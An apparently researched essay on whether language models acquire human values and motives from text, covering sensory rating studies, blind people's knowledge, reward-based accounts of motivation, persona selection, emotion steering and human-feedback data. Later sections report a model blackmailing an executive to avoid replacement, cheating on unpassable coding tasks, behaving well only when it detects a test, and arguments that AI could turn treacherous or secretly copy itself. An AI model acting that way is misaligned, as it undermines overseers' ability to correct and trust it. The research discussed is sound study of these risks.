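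They also examined whether pictures help. GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while the older GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. The more closely a feature was tied to vision in people's ratings, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on it. This link accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, compared with 26% for Gemini. Some of the improvement was in touch, perhaps because how a thing looks is a clue to how it feels. The newer models differed from the older ones in other ways too, so pictures may not account for all of the improvement. Pictures also don't guarantee that a model's ratings will match people's. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o-mini, a later and smaller model that also accepts images, rated how visual things are, its ratings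 had a correlation of −0.08 with people's.

### Knowledge that models don't volunteer

Wu's team then trained GPT-4o-mini further on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 words. The similarity between its distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. When the team trained it on Dutch ratings instead, the English score rose to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the model's score on motor features also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

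The model could hardly have learned how people experience so many other things from a couple of thousand rated words. It probably learned much of this during pretraining, and the ratings trained it to express what it had learned. But some of the gain may only reflect better use of the rating scale. When Wu and colleagues trained a model on sensory ratings presented as questions and answers, it did no better than the original on five of the 11 features.

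*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) found a similar mismatch in much newer models. It asked 21 models for four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The models gave far more verbal associations than people did, and far fewer emotions and other inner states. They also mentioned the senses, emotions and social life for different words than people did. The best model's answers had a correlation of 0.38 with people's, whereas two groups of people would be expected to reach about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

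The people in that experiment responded to German words, while the models were given English translations, which might explain a little of the gap. But a second experiment, with different words and categories, gave almost the same result (0.37, against 0.92 between people).

When asked directly how strongly a noun relates to emotion, movement, colour and so on, the best model scored 0.76, not far below the human level of 0.87, and larger models did better. The main exception was sensory features, where ratings remained well below the human level. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human level when rating and 32% when listing. Base models' lists were somewhat more human-like, so post-training seems to have widened the gap.

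This suggests a practical risk. Suppose a man asks an assistant to plan a day of moving house with his 80-year-old mother. If he asked whether carrying boxes would tire her, the answer would surely be yes, but without that question the assistant might not schedule a rest. A model that can answer questions about fatigue but doesn't account for it unprompted could do as much harm as one that can't answer them. Listing associations is very different from planning a day, though, so researchers would have to test this separately.

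### Concepts from language alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about text. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they concluded that important aspects of human concepts can emerge from language prediction without any contact with the physical world. They gave models a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had them supply the word. After 24 examples, Llama 3 70B named the right object 89% of the time. The researchers then used the model's internal numbers to work out which objects it treats as similar, and to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. This predicted 52.4% of people's choices, compared with 43.5% for an older method based on single words and 33.3% for guessing. The internal numbers also corresponded closely to patterns of activity in people's brains.

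This is compatible with the rating studies. Guitars and violins both have strings, are made of wood and are played at concerts, so a model can learn that they are similar without learning what a player's fingers do. Models seem to learn the relations between things from text better than they learn the bodily experience of any one of them. Whether that is enough for learning values depends on how much of a value consists of its relations to other things, as in Schwartz's circle, and how much consists of a feeling.

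### What people learn about colours they have never seen

People who have been blind from birth also know some things only from language and inference. Many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green, according to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke was too pessimistic in thinking that a blind person could repeat that marigolds are yellow but might take yellow to be a texture.

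Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people born blind and a similar number of sighted people to sort 30 animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups' sortings correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people put white animals such as polar bears, sheep and swans together, while blind people formed no such groups.

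The low score for colour is surprising, because sighted people found colour the easiest of the three to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known colour best. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people instead infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For example, blind participants judged bats to have the texture of mammals and the shape of birds. Such inferences work for shape and texture but not for colour, since nothing else about a polar bear and a swan suggests that both are white.

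Blind people make similar inferences about manufactured objects. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind and sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected more colours on a fairy-tale book than on an instruction manual. Blind participants explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that bright colours attract a child's attention. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.59 with those of sighted people, compared with 0.72 among sighted people.

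A text-only version of GPT-4 reached about 0.5 with both groups. Its explanation for the manual began "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one. A sighted person would write the same thing, so we can learn little from the phrase about how the model got its answer. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether it reasons from an object's purpose, as blind people do, or relies on its much larger memory for text. Memory gives models an advantage with plain facts. For example, GPT-4 calls axolotls pink, whereas in one study only half of the blind participants called bananas yellow.

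These experiments support the view that language can replace a missing sense to a considerable degree. But blind people still have a body and four other senses. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people mimed animals and objects too large to handle less often than sighted people did, but there was no such difference for objects they could pick up. They could draw on their own experience of handling a banana, for example, whereas a text-only model has no bodily experience to draw on.

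Colour also matters less to most people than pain does. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* comes a little closer to values. It reports that colour-blind people link colours with emotions much as other people do, whether they see the colours or only read their names. So people can apparently learn which feelings go with a sensation without having the sensation. But the colour-blind participants had felt the emotions, so people born unable to feel pain would be a closer comparison.

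### Values in the body

One argument from evolutionary biology is that the body has goals, most of which people can't report. It keeps blood sugar and temperature within narrow limits, fights infections and destroys cells that might become cancerous. People learned this through dissection and experiments, not introspection. Even an AI trained on everything people say they want would therefore learn little from it about what keeps them alive.

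The argument's best cases are those in which what people say conflicts with what their bodies need or can withstand. A girl with anorexia says that she shouldn't eat today, while her heart rate is falling dangerously. A martial artist tells a sparring robot to hold nothing back, but the robot still needs an accurate estimate of how much force her elbow can take.

If a value is something a person treats as worth pursuing, keeping blood sugar steady is not a value, any more than a thermostat values a warm room. The person values health, and the facts about blood sugar show how to protect it. Text is a good source for such facts because medical researchers had to discover them and write them down. It can't supply the current state of a particular person's heart, which would take a sensor. The body's goals also don't settle what to do. Someone dying in severe pain may refuse further treatment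 while their body is still working to stay alive, and many people would want a carer to respect the refusal.

In December 2026, the psychologist M. J. Crockett argued in *What AI Can't Know* that ethical wisdom is embodied and depends on relationships. Crockett describes lying in the grass with a Buddhist teacher a few days before the teacher's heart surgery, being distracted, and worrying for weeks about having wasted their last moments together. A chatbot can quote any Buddhist scripture at any hour, but it can't be physically present with someone. On this view, people learn compassion in one another's company, and no number of teachings can replace that.

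Crockett also doubts the evidence that models resemble people. *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines* (Ross, 2026) reports a talk in which Crockett criticised experiments that take place entirely on a computer, such as a game in which participants get $10 and can share it with an anonymous stranger. In Crockett's view, such a game captures only a "narrow sliver" of human generosity, so a model that matches people's choices in it has not captured generosity. This is a fair criticism of much research on models' values, but such a narrow test also can't show that a model hasn't learned what generosity is.

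### When words are enough

People often make good judgements about experiences they have never had. A male midwife will never go into labour, but he can learn when to offer pain relief from women's accounts and from watching them. Even people who have had the same experience depend on words and outward signs to judge what someone else feels, since nobody can feel another person's toothache.

Models can also judge well from descriptions. They have never ridden a bus or sat through a job interview, but they did well on the everyday norms that Strimling and colleagues tested. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, found that people rated a model's moral expertise about as highly as a human specialist's. These ratings measure how wise the answers seem, and fluent writing may account for some of the result.

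Researchers sometimes design tests that leave out feeling. In *Crocodile Tears*, Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025) assessed models using a theory of moral intelligence. They removed its emotional processes because AI models don't have them, as the Ash Center's *Q&A* explains, leaving expertise, sensitivity, coherence and transparency. A high score on those four would show that a model can recognise and reason about a moral problem, which is what most people want from advice.

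Comfort may be different. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* distinguishes sharing a person's feelings from caring about their welfare, and suggests that physical presence and shared vulnerability may remain uniquely human. A frightened patient may want her hand held by someone who could also fall ill. A model can know this and still be unable to comfort her that way. Crockett's argument is therefore a better account of what people need from each other than of what a model can know about them.

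### Pain, hunger and fatigue

The rating studies barely test the sensations that matter most to this dispute. The Lancaster norms have a single question for everything people feel inside their bodies, so a model could do well on it without distinguishing hunger from nausea. On this question, GPT-4 agreed with individual people almost as closely as they agreed with one another, while GPT-3.5 agreed much less. "Hungry" appears in the task mainly as one of five examples that show participants how to use the scale. The 14 features that Chlapanis and colleagues had models rate include touch, taste and movement, but not pain, hunger or fatigue.

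The ratings also measure how strongly a word is associated with a sensation, not how bad the sensation is or what people would give up to end it. A model could correctly rate "migraine" as a word about the inside of the body and still predict poorly whether someone would miss a daughter's wedding because of one. A better test would have models predict such choices and how they change when the same people are hungry, exhausted or in pain. Text may be a poor guide to these changes because people seldom write when these states are at their worst. They write afterwards, from memory, when they feel better.

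## Does learning from text give a model human motivation, or only a description of it?

People learn about their bodies from pain and hunger, which also make them act. Someone with a migraine lies down in a dark room without first working out that it would help. A model trained on thousands of accounts of migraine can predict that people will lie down, but it may still have nothing that moves it to act as pain moves a person. The same goes for sympathy, shame and pride. Whether text can supply such motives depends partly on where people get them, which researchers also disagree about.

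### Sympathy, approval and the brain

In *Social drives 1*, Steven Byrnes describes the brain as running a reinforcement learning algorithm. On his account, innate drives are circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which also regulate functions such as temperature and breathing. These circuits send out reward signals, which can be pleasant or unpleasant. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, the reward is the signal in its brain, not the cheese. A desire is a learned idea that was active just before a reward and has come to seem good in itself, which is how someone can want world peace. If a desire stops predicting reward, the brain unlearns it.

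Byrnes thinks that much of human kindness, and some human cruelty, comes from a single brain circuit that responds to other people's feelings. The circuit's effect on someone depends on whether they see the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about them.

| | Ben isn't thinking about Anna | Ben is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Friend or idol | Sympathy Reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval Reward: she wants him to like and admire her |
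| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation Reward: she wants to pick a fight with him |

Sympathy Reward makes Ben's suffering unpleasant for Anna, which gives her a reason to help him. But looking away would also stop the unpleasant feeling, so she has about as good a reason to do that. Byrnes is more puzzled that people ever keep looking than that they look away. Part of his explanation is Approval Reward, which makes it pleasant to imagine being someone others admire for their compassion.

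In this account, imagining is enough because a thought can trigger a reward. Anna may realise an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment, and feel pleased then. In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes uses this to explain why people follow norms when nobody is watching. It would also explain how people stick to long plans. If Anna is saving for a car she will buy in three months, she can feel proud today by imagining what her friends would think.

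Some of this is standard neuroscience. Researchers have found neurons in the hypothalamus that are active when an animal is hungry and others that are active when it is full, and they have good evidence that dopamine carries a signal much like the one in reward-learning algorithms. But nobody has found the circuit for compassion and spite. Byrnes calls its neurons hypothesised, and he concedes that several circuits could have produced the behaviour he attributes to one. Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward are his names for clusters of situations, so they would be harder to find in a brain than hunger. His account fits a lot of everyday behaviour, but it is hard to refute with everyday examples because it covers both comforting a friend and picking a fight.

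### How much comes from culture?

A rival view is that human motivation comes mostly from culture. On this view, once people have food and shelter, their innate drives do little to guide their everyday choices, so they rely on ideas of what someone like them should do. They learn these ideas from parents, friends and strangers. For example, they hear "honest" so often alongside "good" and "decent" that they come to like the idea of honesty too.

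The best evidence for this view is historical. For thousands of years, people lived beside slaves and few objected to slavery itself. Then, over a few generations, most of the world came to find it abhorrent. Human genes can't have changed much in that time, but what people said and wrote did. If morality is mostly culture, a training corpus contains much of what people build their values from, and a model learns from it by prediction, perhaps much as people do.

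But the liking must have a source. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes points out that people copy selectively. Someone is more likely to take up skateboarding if a person they admire does it, and less likely if a person they despise does. The information is the same in both cases, so something else must determine whether they copy it. Abolitionists described the suffering of slaves in detail, which would have made little sense if their readers had no sympathy to appeal to, so the history of slavery doesn't settle the question.

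Genes probably can't make people dislike infidelity directly, and most values must grow out of simpler beginnings. A gene can help build a detector for sweet taste because the nerves from the tongue arrive at a predictable place. But a child learns the idea of cheating on a partner years after birth, and genes can't specify in advance where in the brain that idea will be. People born blind still care about others even though they use parts of their brains quite differently from sighted people, which suggests that caring doesn't depend on a fixed brain layout.

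One objection is that a simple detector can train a more complex one. A newly hatched chick follows the first large moving thing it sees, usually its mother, and then learns what she looks like. Evolution could also have used signals from inside the body, such as hunger, which existed long before animals had complex ideas. The argument rules out a gene for honesty, but Byrnes proposes a simple circuit whose effects spread by learning. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how much the circuit contributes to human motivation, and even the cultural view needs some form of reward to turn an idea about goodness into a wish to be good.

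### People who know right from wrong and don't act on it

Psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness and lack of remorse, seems to show that knowing about values isn't enough to produce motivation. In 2010 Maaike Cima and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy volunteers. In each dilemma, someone could bring about a better overall result by harming a person. All three groups showed the same pattern of answers, judging it less acceptable to do this through physical contact, such as a push, than from a distance. Cima and colleagues concluded that psychopaths understand right and wrong but don't care.

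The study included only 14 psychopaths, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference, and other studies have found differences. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair asked ten psychopaths and ten other offenders whether various acts would still be wrong if the rules allowed them. Most people say that talking in class would then be fine but hitting another child would not. The psychopaths tended to call both wrong. They may not have understood the difference, or they may have wanted to look reformed. In 2012 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues tried to remove the incentive to condemn everything by telling 109 prisoners how many of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Overall psychopathy scores then didn't predict how accurately the prisoners identified those acts, although some specific traits, including shallow emotions, did to a degree. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall,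 Watts and Lilienfeld found a small link between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. Psychopaths' moral knowledge is therefore slightly impaired, but the impairment looks far too small to explain the difference in their behaviour.

Brain damage can disrupt a person's motivation without impairing their ability to describe human motivation. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a patient known as EVR, who had been a successful professional and a respected family man. An operation for a tumour had removed much of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Afterwards he was still highly intelligent, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt with a disreputable business partner and divorced twice. Saver and Damasio asked him to suggest ways out of awkward social situations, foresee the consequences of actions, plan how to make friends and reason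 about a moral dilemma. He did as well as healthy people or better. Damasio later recalled that after listing many sensible options, EVR said he still wouldn't know what to do.

This evidence comes from one patient, EVR, who was indecisive rather than callous. Later studies found that damage like his can also change moral judgements. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that six patients with damage in this area were unusually willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several others, though their answers to other moral questions were normal. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. They behaved worse than EVR and, unlike him, did badly on tests of moral reasoning.

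Perhaps children need feelings to acquire moral knowledge but adults don't need them to keep it. A language model acquired the knowledge without ever having the feelings, so it learned in a way that no child does. The patients show that people can have moral knowledge without being motivated by it. We can't infer from them whether a language model's knowledge brings motivation, because that knowledge is connected to the model's behaviour in a different way.

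### Imitation without a wish to imitate

When a person hears someone apologise, their brain predicts sounds. To apologise themselves, they have to send commands to their mouth, and there is no simple way to convert the predicted sounds into those commands. People therefore imitate only when they have some motive to. A language model needs no such motive, because its predictions are its behaviour. During pretraining, a model that sees "sorry" as the next word becomes more likely to produce "sorry" in the same context, which Byrnes calls the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

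On Byrnes's account, a woman who consoles a stranger on a forum after the stranger's dog has died does so out of sympathy and perhaps a wish for approval. A model trained on such posts learns to write the consoling reply and acquires whatever human-like habits and desires help predict it, but not the drive that led her to write it. The model's kindness should still be fairly reliable. People who console strangers online are rarely plotting against them, so a model that continues the conversation as a person would is unlikely to turn on the stranger.

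*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned a behaviour from a description alone. Researchers trained the model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of German answers. When they then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German. A person could learn the same fact and go on speaking English. So learning only a description of human motivation is less of a limitation for a language model than it would be for a person. But the researchers had to tell the model to respond as Pangolin. Training data describes both good and dishonest people, and something else has to determine which of them a model acts like.

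Some descriptions of human motives also refer to things a model doesn't have, such as a body. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, why people crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". It had learned how people talk about the craving, but it can't eat and has no blood sugar to maintain. Kindness is different because a kind act often consists mostly of saying kind words, which a model can do.

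### Will success wear the kindness away?

Byrnes does not expect imitated kindness to last if developers rely increasingly on scored tasks. In his account, some of a model's behaviour after pretraining is incoherent or grumpy, much of it is reliably kind, and a little is kind only until the model could gain from treachery. Human feedback removes most of the grumpy behaviour, but it cannot separate the two sorts of kindness because they look the same to a judge. Training on scored tasks then strengthens whatever succeeds, which can include lying and cheating.

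Byrnes gives no numbers, but a simple formula shows what his prediction depends on:

treacherous ÷ lasting kindness, after training = (the same ratio before) × aⁿ

Here n is the number of rounds of training, and a is treachery's advantage in each round. Suppose lasting kindness starts out nine times as common as treachery. If treachery succeeds twice as often (a = 2), it makes up 64% of the kind-looking behaviour after four rounds. If it succeeds only 10% more often (a = 1.1), it takes 24 rounds to become more common than lasting kindness. If it has no advantage (a = 1), the ratio never changes.

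Later training could reverse a model's character while teaching it almost nothing new. Byrnes guesses that pretraining multiplies the chance of success on the difficult proof by 10⁴⁷, and that everything afterwards multiplies it by only 300. But a factor of 81 is enough to change the odds of lasting kindness from nine to one in favour to nine to one against.

The most direct objection is that developers can lower the advantage. Early scored tasks often had bugs that let a model pass by cheating, and fixing those bugs removes the reward for cheating. Byrnes agrees this would help but doubts the advantage can reach zero, because an AI could do better at almost any goal by secretly copying itself and gathering resources.

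Byrnes gives a more general argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.) He argues that an AI that can run a company for years must either imitate people who can, or have goals and search for actions that achieve them. He thinks this search makes an AI ruthless by default, because it turns a rule such as "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He also thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so he expects developers to turn to search eventually.

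One reader objected that a model could become goal-directed and still keep human goals, because it started by imitating people who have social instincts. Byrnes answered by imagining millions of models sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To develop new sciences there, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. If they kept whatever seemed right, errors would accumulate, so they would have to keep what works, and over the centuries the influence of the original text would fade. The reader replied that people have also kept what works for thousands of years, and their social instincts stopped them from becoming ruthless.

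This exchange shows why it may matter whether a model has a drive or only a learned habit of kindness. Every human generation is born with the drive, which keeps rewarding kindness even when a culture becomes crueler. A model has only what it learned from the text, and if later training weakens that, nothing in the model restores it. The reader could still be right if a kind model tends to stay kind without the drive, for example because it avoids strategies that would make it less kind, but that would have to be tested.

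There is little direct evidence so far. In 2025 Byrnes cited reports from heavy users that newer "reasoning" models, which developers had trained more on scored tasks, lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had the impression that human-like characters explained assistants' behaviour as well as ever during 2025, even though post-training grew a lot that year. These informal observations are compatible, because a human-like character can also cheat. Byrnes is confident in his prediction about AI that learns from reward without imitating people at all, but he does not claim to know whether language models will stay kind as they become more capable.

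### Emotions that change what a model does

To find out what a model acquires, researchers can look for something like a motive inside it and then change it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion they calculated

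emotion vector = average activity in that emotion's stories − average activity across all the emotions

and then removed patterns that also appeared in unemotional text. The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user says that they feel great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for more. The "terrified" vector is more active when the dose is a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it is 1,000 mg, although the user is cheerful in both cases.

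The researchers next asked the model to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind used to rank chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then added an emotion vector to the model's activations while it processed some of the activities, a technique called steering. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time over some alternative would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile".

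Steering also affected more serious choices. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering it slightly toward "desperate" raised this to 72%, and steering it by the same amount toward "calm" lowered it to zero. On programming tasks that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers suppressed "desperate" and about 70% when they amplified it. The written reasoning in one of these cheating runs showed no sign of desperation.

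A pure description of desperation would not have this effect. If motivation is whatever makes an agent act on a goal, these vectors are at least part of the model's motivation. But they may work like a note to a novelist that the hero is now desperate. The novelist then has the hero do desperate things, without feeling desperate herself. We can separate a novelist's motives from her hero's because she has a life outside the book. It is much less clear what would count as the model's own motives, apart from those of the character whose lines it produces.

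The vectors also differ from human emotions in how long they last. A hungry person stays hungry while talking about something else. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors mostly track whatever emotion matters for the next few words, and they couldn't find lasting activity that represented the assistant's mood, though the model could still recover the emotion from earlier text. The model also uses the same vectors for the assistant, users and characters in stories. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. They expect models to represent hunger and tiredness too, but assistants rarely express them outside role-play.

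### A character learned from the corpus

The assistant shares emotions with fictional characters, which fits the persona selection model that Marks and colleagues describe. During pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting a story requires some idea of what the people in it want. Post-training then picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, a base model contains the motives of thousands of characters but has no particular motives of its own.

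The most striking support comes from training with unexpected side effects. When researchers trained a model to write code with security flaws, it began to express wishes to harm people and take over the world. According to the persona selection model, this happens because the training teaches the model to play the sort of character who would sabotage code without being asked, and such a character is probably malicious. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, the model does not become malicious in general, because writing it is then just following instructions. In another study, researchers found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this malice and was also active for quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Anthropic calls patterns that control a model's character traits "persona vectors".

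Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its play seemed to get worse when it did. Google probably didn't deliberately train it to panic. A human player might well panic in the same position, so a model that simulates a human-like player could pick up this reaction from text.

It is harder to show that the model has no goals beyond the character's. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. At one extreme, the model is an alien creature that plays the assistant for its own purposes and could stop. At the other, it is like a computer's operating system, and only the character running on it has goals. They are unsure which view is closest to the truth. They note that programs have learned superhuman chess from reward alone, without human examples, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without a character learned from text. But they expect training to reuse the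 characters a model already has, because that is easier than building a new kind of agent.

In one test, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user offers it one of two tasks and tosses a coin to decide. Heads meant a simple probability problem, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message, not write the assistant's answer. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the message, the base model gave the two results about equal chances on average. So the preference came from post-training, and it influenced text that the assistant was not supposed to be writing. This is some evidence against the view that the model just simulates a conversation, since the assistant's preferences shouldn't affect a user's coin toss. But the preference could have spilled over from heavy training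 on one character, so the result can be explained without an alien creature behind the assistant.

*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the persona selection model as roughly true but predicts that it will fail. The training text contains many kind people but no kind superintelligence. If training on scored tasks makes a model far more capable than any person, it will face choices that no character in the text faced, and it will have to extend its character's values to them. People extend their values by living with new facts and reflecting on them. Training on mathematics and programming problems is a very different process, so the paper predicts that it will lead to different values.

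In the comments, one reader pointed out that people have no example of a kind superintelligence to copy either, so any way of making them much more intelligent could also change their values. Another expected the motives that post-training strengthened to persist as a model improved, because it never suddenly has to guess how a superintelligence behaves. This reader thought the danger was a character that only pretends to be good until it becomes powerful. The reader attributed this danger to the choice of character, whereas Byrnes attributes the similar problem of treacherous kindness to the pressure to succeed.

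### What would tell the positions apart

All these positions predict that a current assistant will be kind in most ordinary conversations, so more examples of kindness won't show which is right. Their predictions differ when training changes or the stakes rise.

| Position | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has only a description of kindness and performs it | Kindness depends on cues, and fails when the model could gain by harming someone unobserved | Kindness that survives such opportunities in unfamiliar settings |
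| Imitation gives human-like motives, and training for success erodes them | Kindness declines as this training grows, even with well-designed tasks | Much more of this training with no decline |
| Training selects a character from the corpus | The effect depends on what the trained behaviour implies about the character | Ruthlessness that spreads from honest work on sound tasks |
| The character holds up only at about human ability | Values drift when the model faces choices unlike any in the text | A far more capable model that extends its values much as thoughtful people would |

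One experiment could test the middle two rows together. Researchers could give copies of one base model the same basic training as assistants, then train them on scored tasks for different lengths of time. One group would get tasks with no known loopholes, another would get tasks that reward cheating, and a third would get the second group's tasks with a note that exploiting loopholes is allowed. Byrnes's account predicts that kindness would decline somewhat in every group, and more after longer training. The persona selection model predicts a marked decline only in the group that cheated without permission. The security-flaw experiments partly favour the second prediction, but the researchers trained the model on examples of bad code, whereas Byrnes is worried about training that rewards success.

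Kindness would be difficult to measure after long training on scored tasks, because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test gives the same answers as one that would behave well anyway. Sofroniew and colleagues ran their blackmail scenario on an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the released version detected the test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. Researchers could compare internal activity as well as behaviour, for example by checking whether a model's emotion vectors still influence its choices after the training.

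## Can human feedback supply what text leaves out?

Pretraining gives a model only what people chose to write, but afterwards developers can ask people for their judgement. Someone who couldn't explain what makes a condolence letter tactless can usually say which of two letters is worse. This is the best reason to expect feedback to fill some of the gaps in a corpus, provided that those judgements are preserved when they are converted into a training signal.

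### From choices to scores

A textbook chapter from Manning explains that reinforcement learning from human feedback emerged for tasks where a reward is hard to design by hand. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Suppose a user writes that their dog died this morning. Answer A offers sympathy and asks about the dog, answer B explains how to dispose of the body, and the rater picks A.

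Developers then train a reward model, which is usually a language model altered to produce a score instead of text. It learns to score answers so that the scores predict the raters' choices, typically through the Bradley-Terry formula:

probability that a rater picks A = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the reward model scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, it predicts that 73% of raters will pick A. If about 88% of raters actually pick A, training widens the gap to 2. Only the gap matters, so the prediction would be the same with scores of 102 and 100. Like the formula for inferring goals from behaviour, this formula treats people as noisily rational, so both formulas count a mistake that most people make as a preference.

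Finally, developers train the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from how it wrote before. As Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases From Pretraining*, this training approximates

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

where a weaker penalty means a larger β. Take β = 1, and suppose that A and B are the only possible answers. If the model used to write the sympathetic answer 10% of the time, a gap of 2 raises this to 45%. If it used to write it once in 1,000 times, the same gap raises it to only 0.7%. Feedback therefore works best on things the model already does now and then.

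A choice between two answers also carries very little information. It settles one yes-or-no question, so it holds at most one bit, and less if the outcome was predictable. If 88% of raters would pick A, a choice holds about 0.53 bits on average. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest open collections of such choices, with 233,319 comparisons. Those choices take up at most 29 kilobytes, about the size of a 5,000-word plain text file, whereas the corpus for Olmo 3 has about 6 trillion tokens.

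That is far too little to describe human values from scratch, but it may be plenty to pick out a description the model already has. Twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one item in a million. If a base model can write as thousands of different characters, a modest number of choices could determine which one answers the user. Comparisons are much better for selecting from what a corpus contains than for adding what it lacks.

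### What the raters were judging

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) had five researchers sort 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, a public feedback dataset from Anthropic, into seven categories of values. Seeking information for immediate use made up 37% of the examples, and wisdom or knowledge made up 31%. The rest were duty and accountability (9.5%), civility and tolerance (7.6%), empathy and helpfulness (6.1%), well-being and peace (5.9%), and justice and rights (3.1%).

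They then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on three whole datasets. (The Alpaca data are instructions with GPT-4's answers.)

| Category | HH-RLHF, chosen answers | HH-RLHF, rejected answers | OpenAI's WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

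The labels seem to reflect the subject of a conversation more than the value the rater rewarded. A question about which branch of the US military has the most personnel is labeled wisdom and knowledge, and a sexist joke that a rater preferred is labeled civility and tolerance. People mostly ask assistants for information, so the large share for wisdom and knowledge is unsurprising. And 1.76% of HH-RLHF is still about 3,000 conversations. The classifier was fairly unreliable on empathy and well-being, so its figures for those two are rough.

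The near-identical columns for chosen and rejected answers matter more, because a reward model learns only from how chosen and rejected answers differ. But the categories are too broad to show every difference. For example, a reply that helps someone buy a slave and one that refuses could both fall under justice and rights.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) examined how paired answers differ in seven human feedback datasets. The researchers subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's and trained a small network to break the result into features, about four per pair. A language model described the features in words, and the researchers estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for answer length.

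Raters often rewarded presentation. On LMArena, where users compare models' answers, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Refusing a request lowered it by 31 points, even though many of the refused requests were harmful. In the HH-RLHF dataset, by contrast, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chance of being preferred by 14 points. Expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by the same amount, which could teach a model to sound surer than it should. Developers often mix such datasets, so the combined training data contains contradictory preferences.

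Some choices are easy to misread because they don't record the rater's reason. In the dataset from Zhang and colleagues, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with the environment, so the raters probably disliked these answers for being irrelevant. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down environmental concern everywhere.

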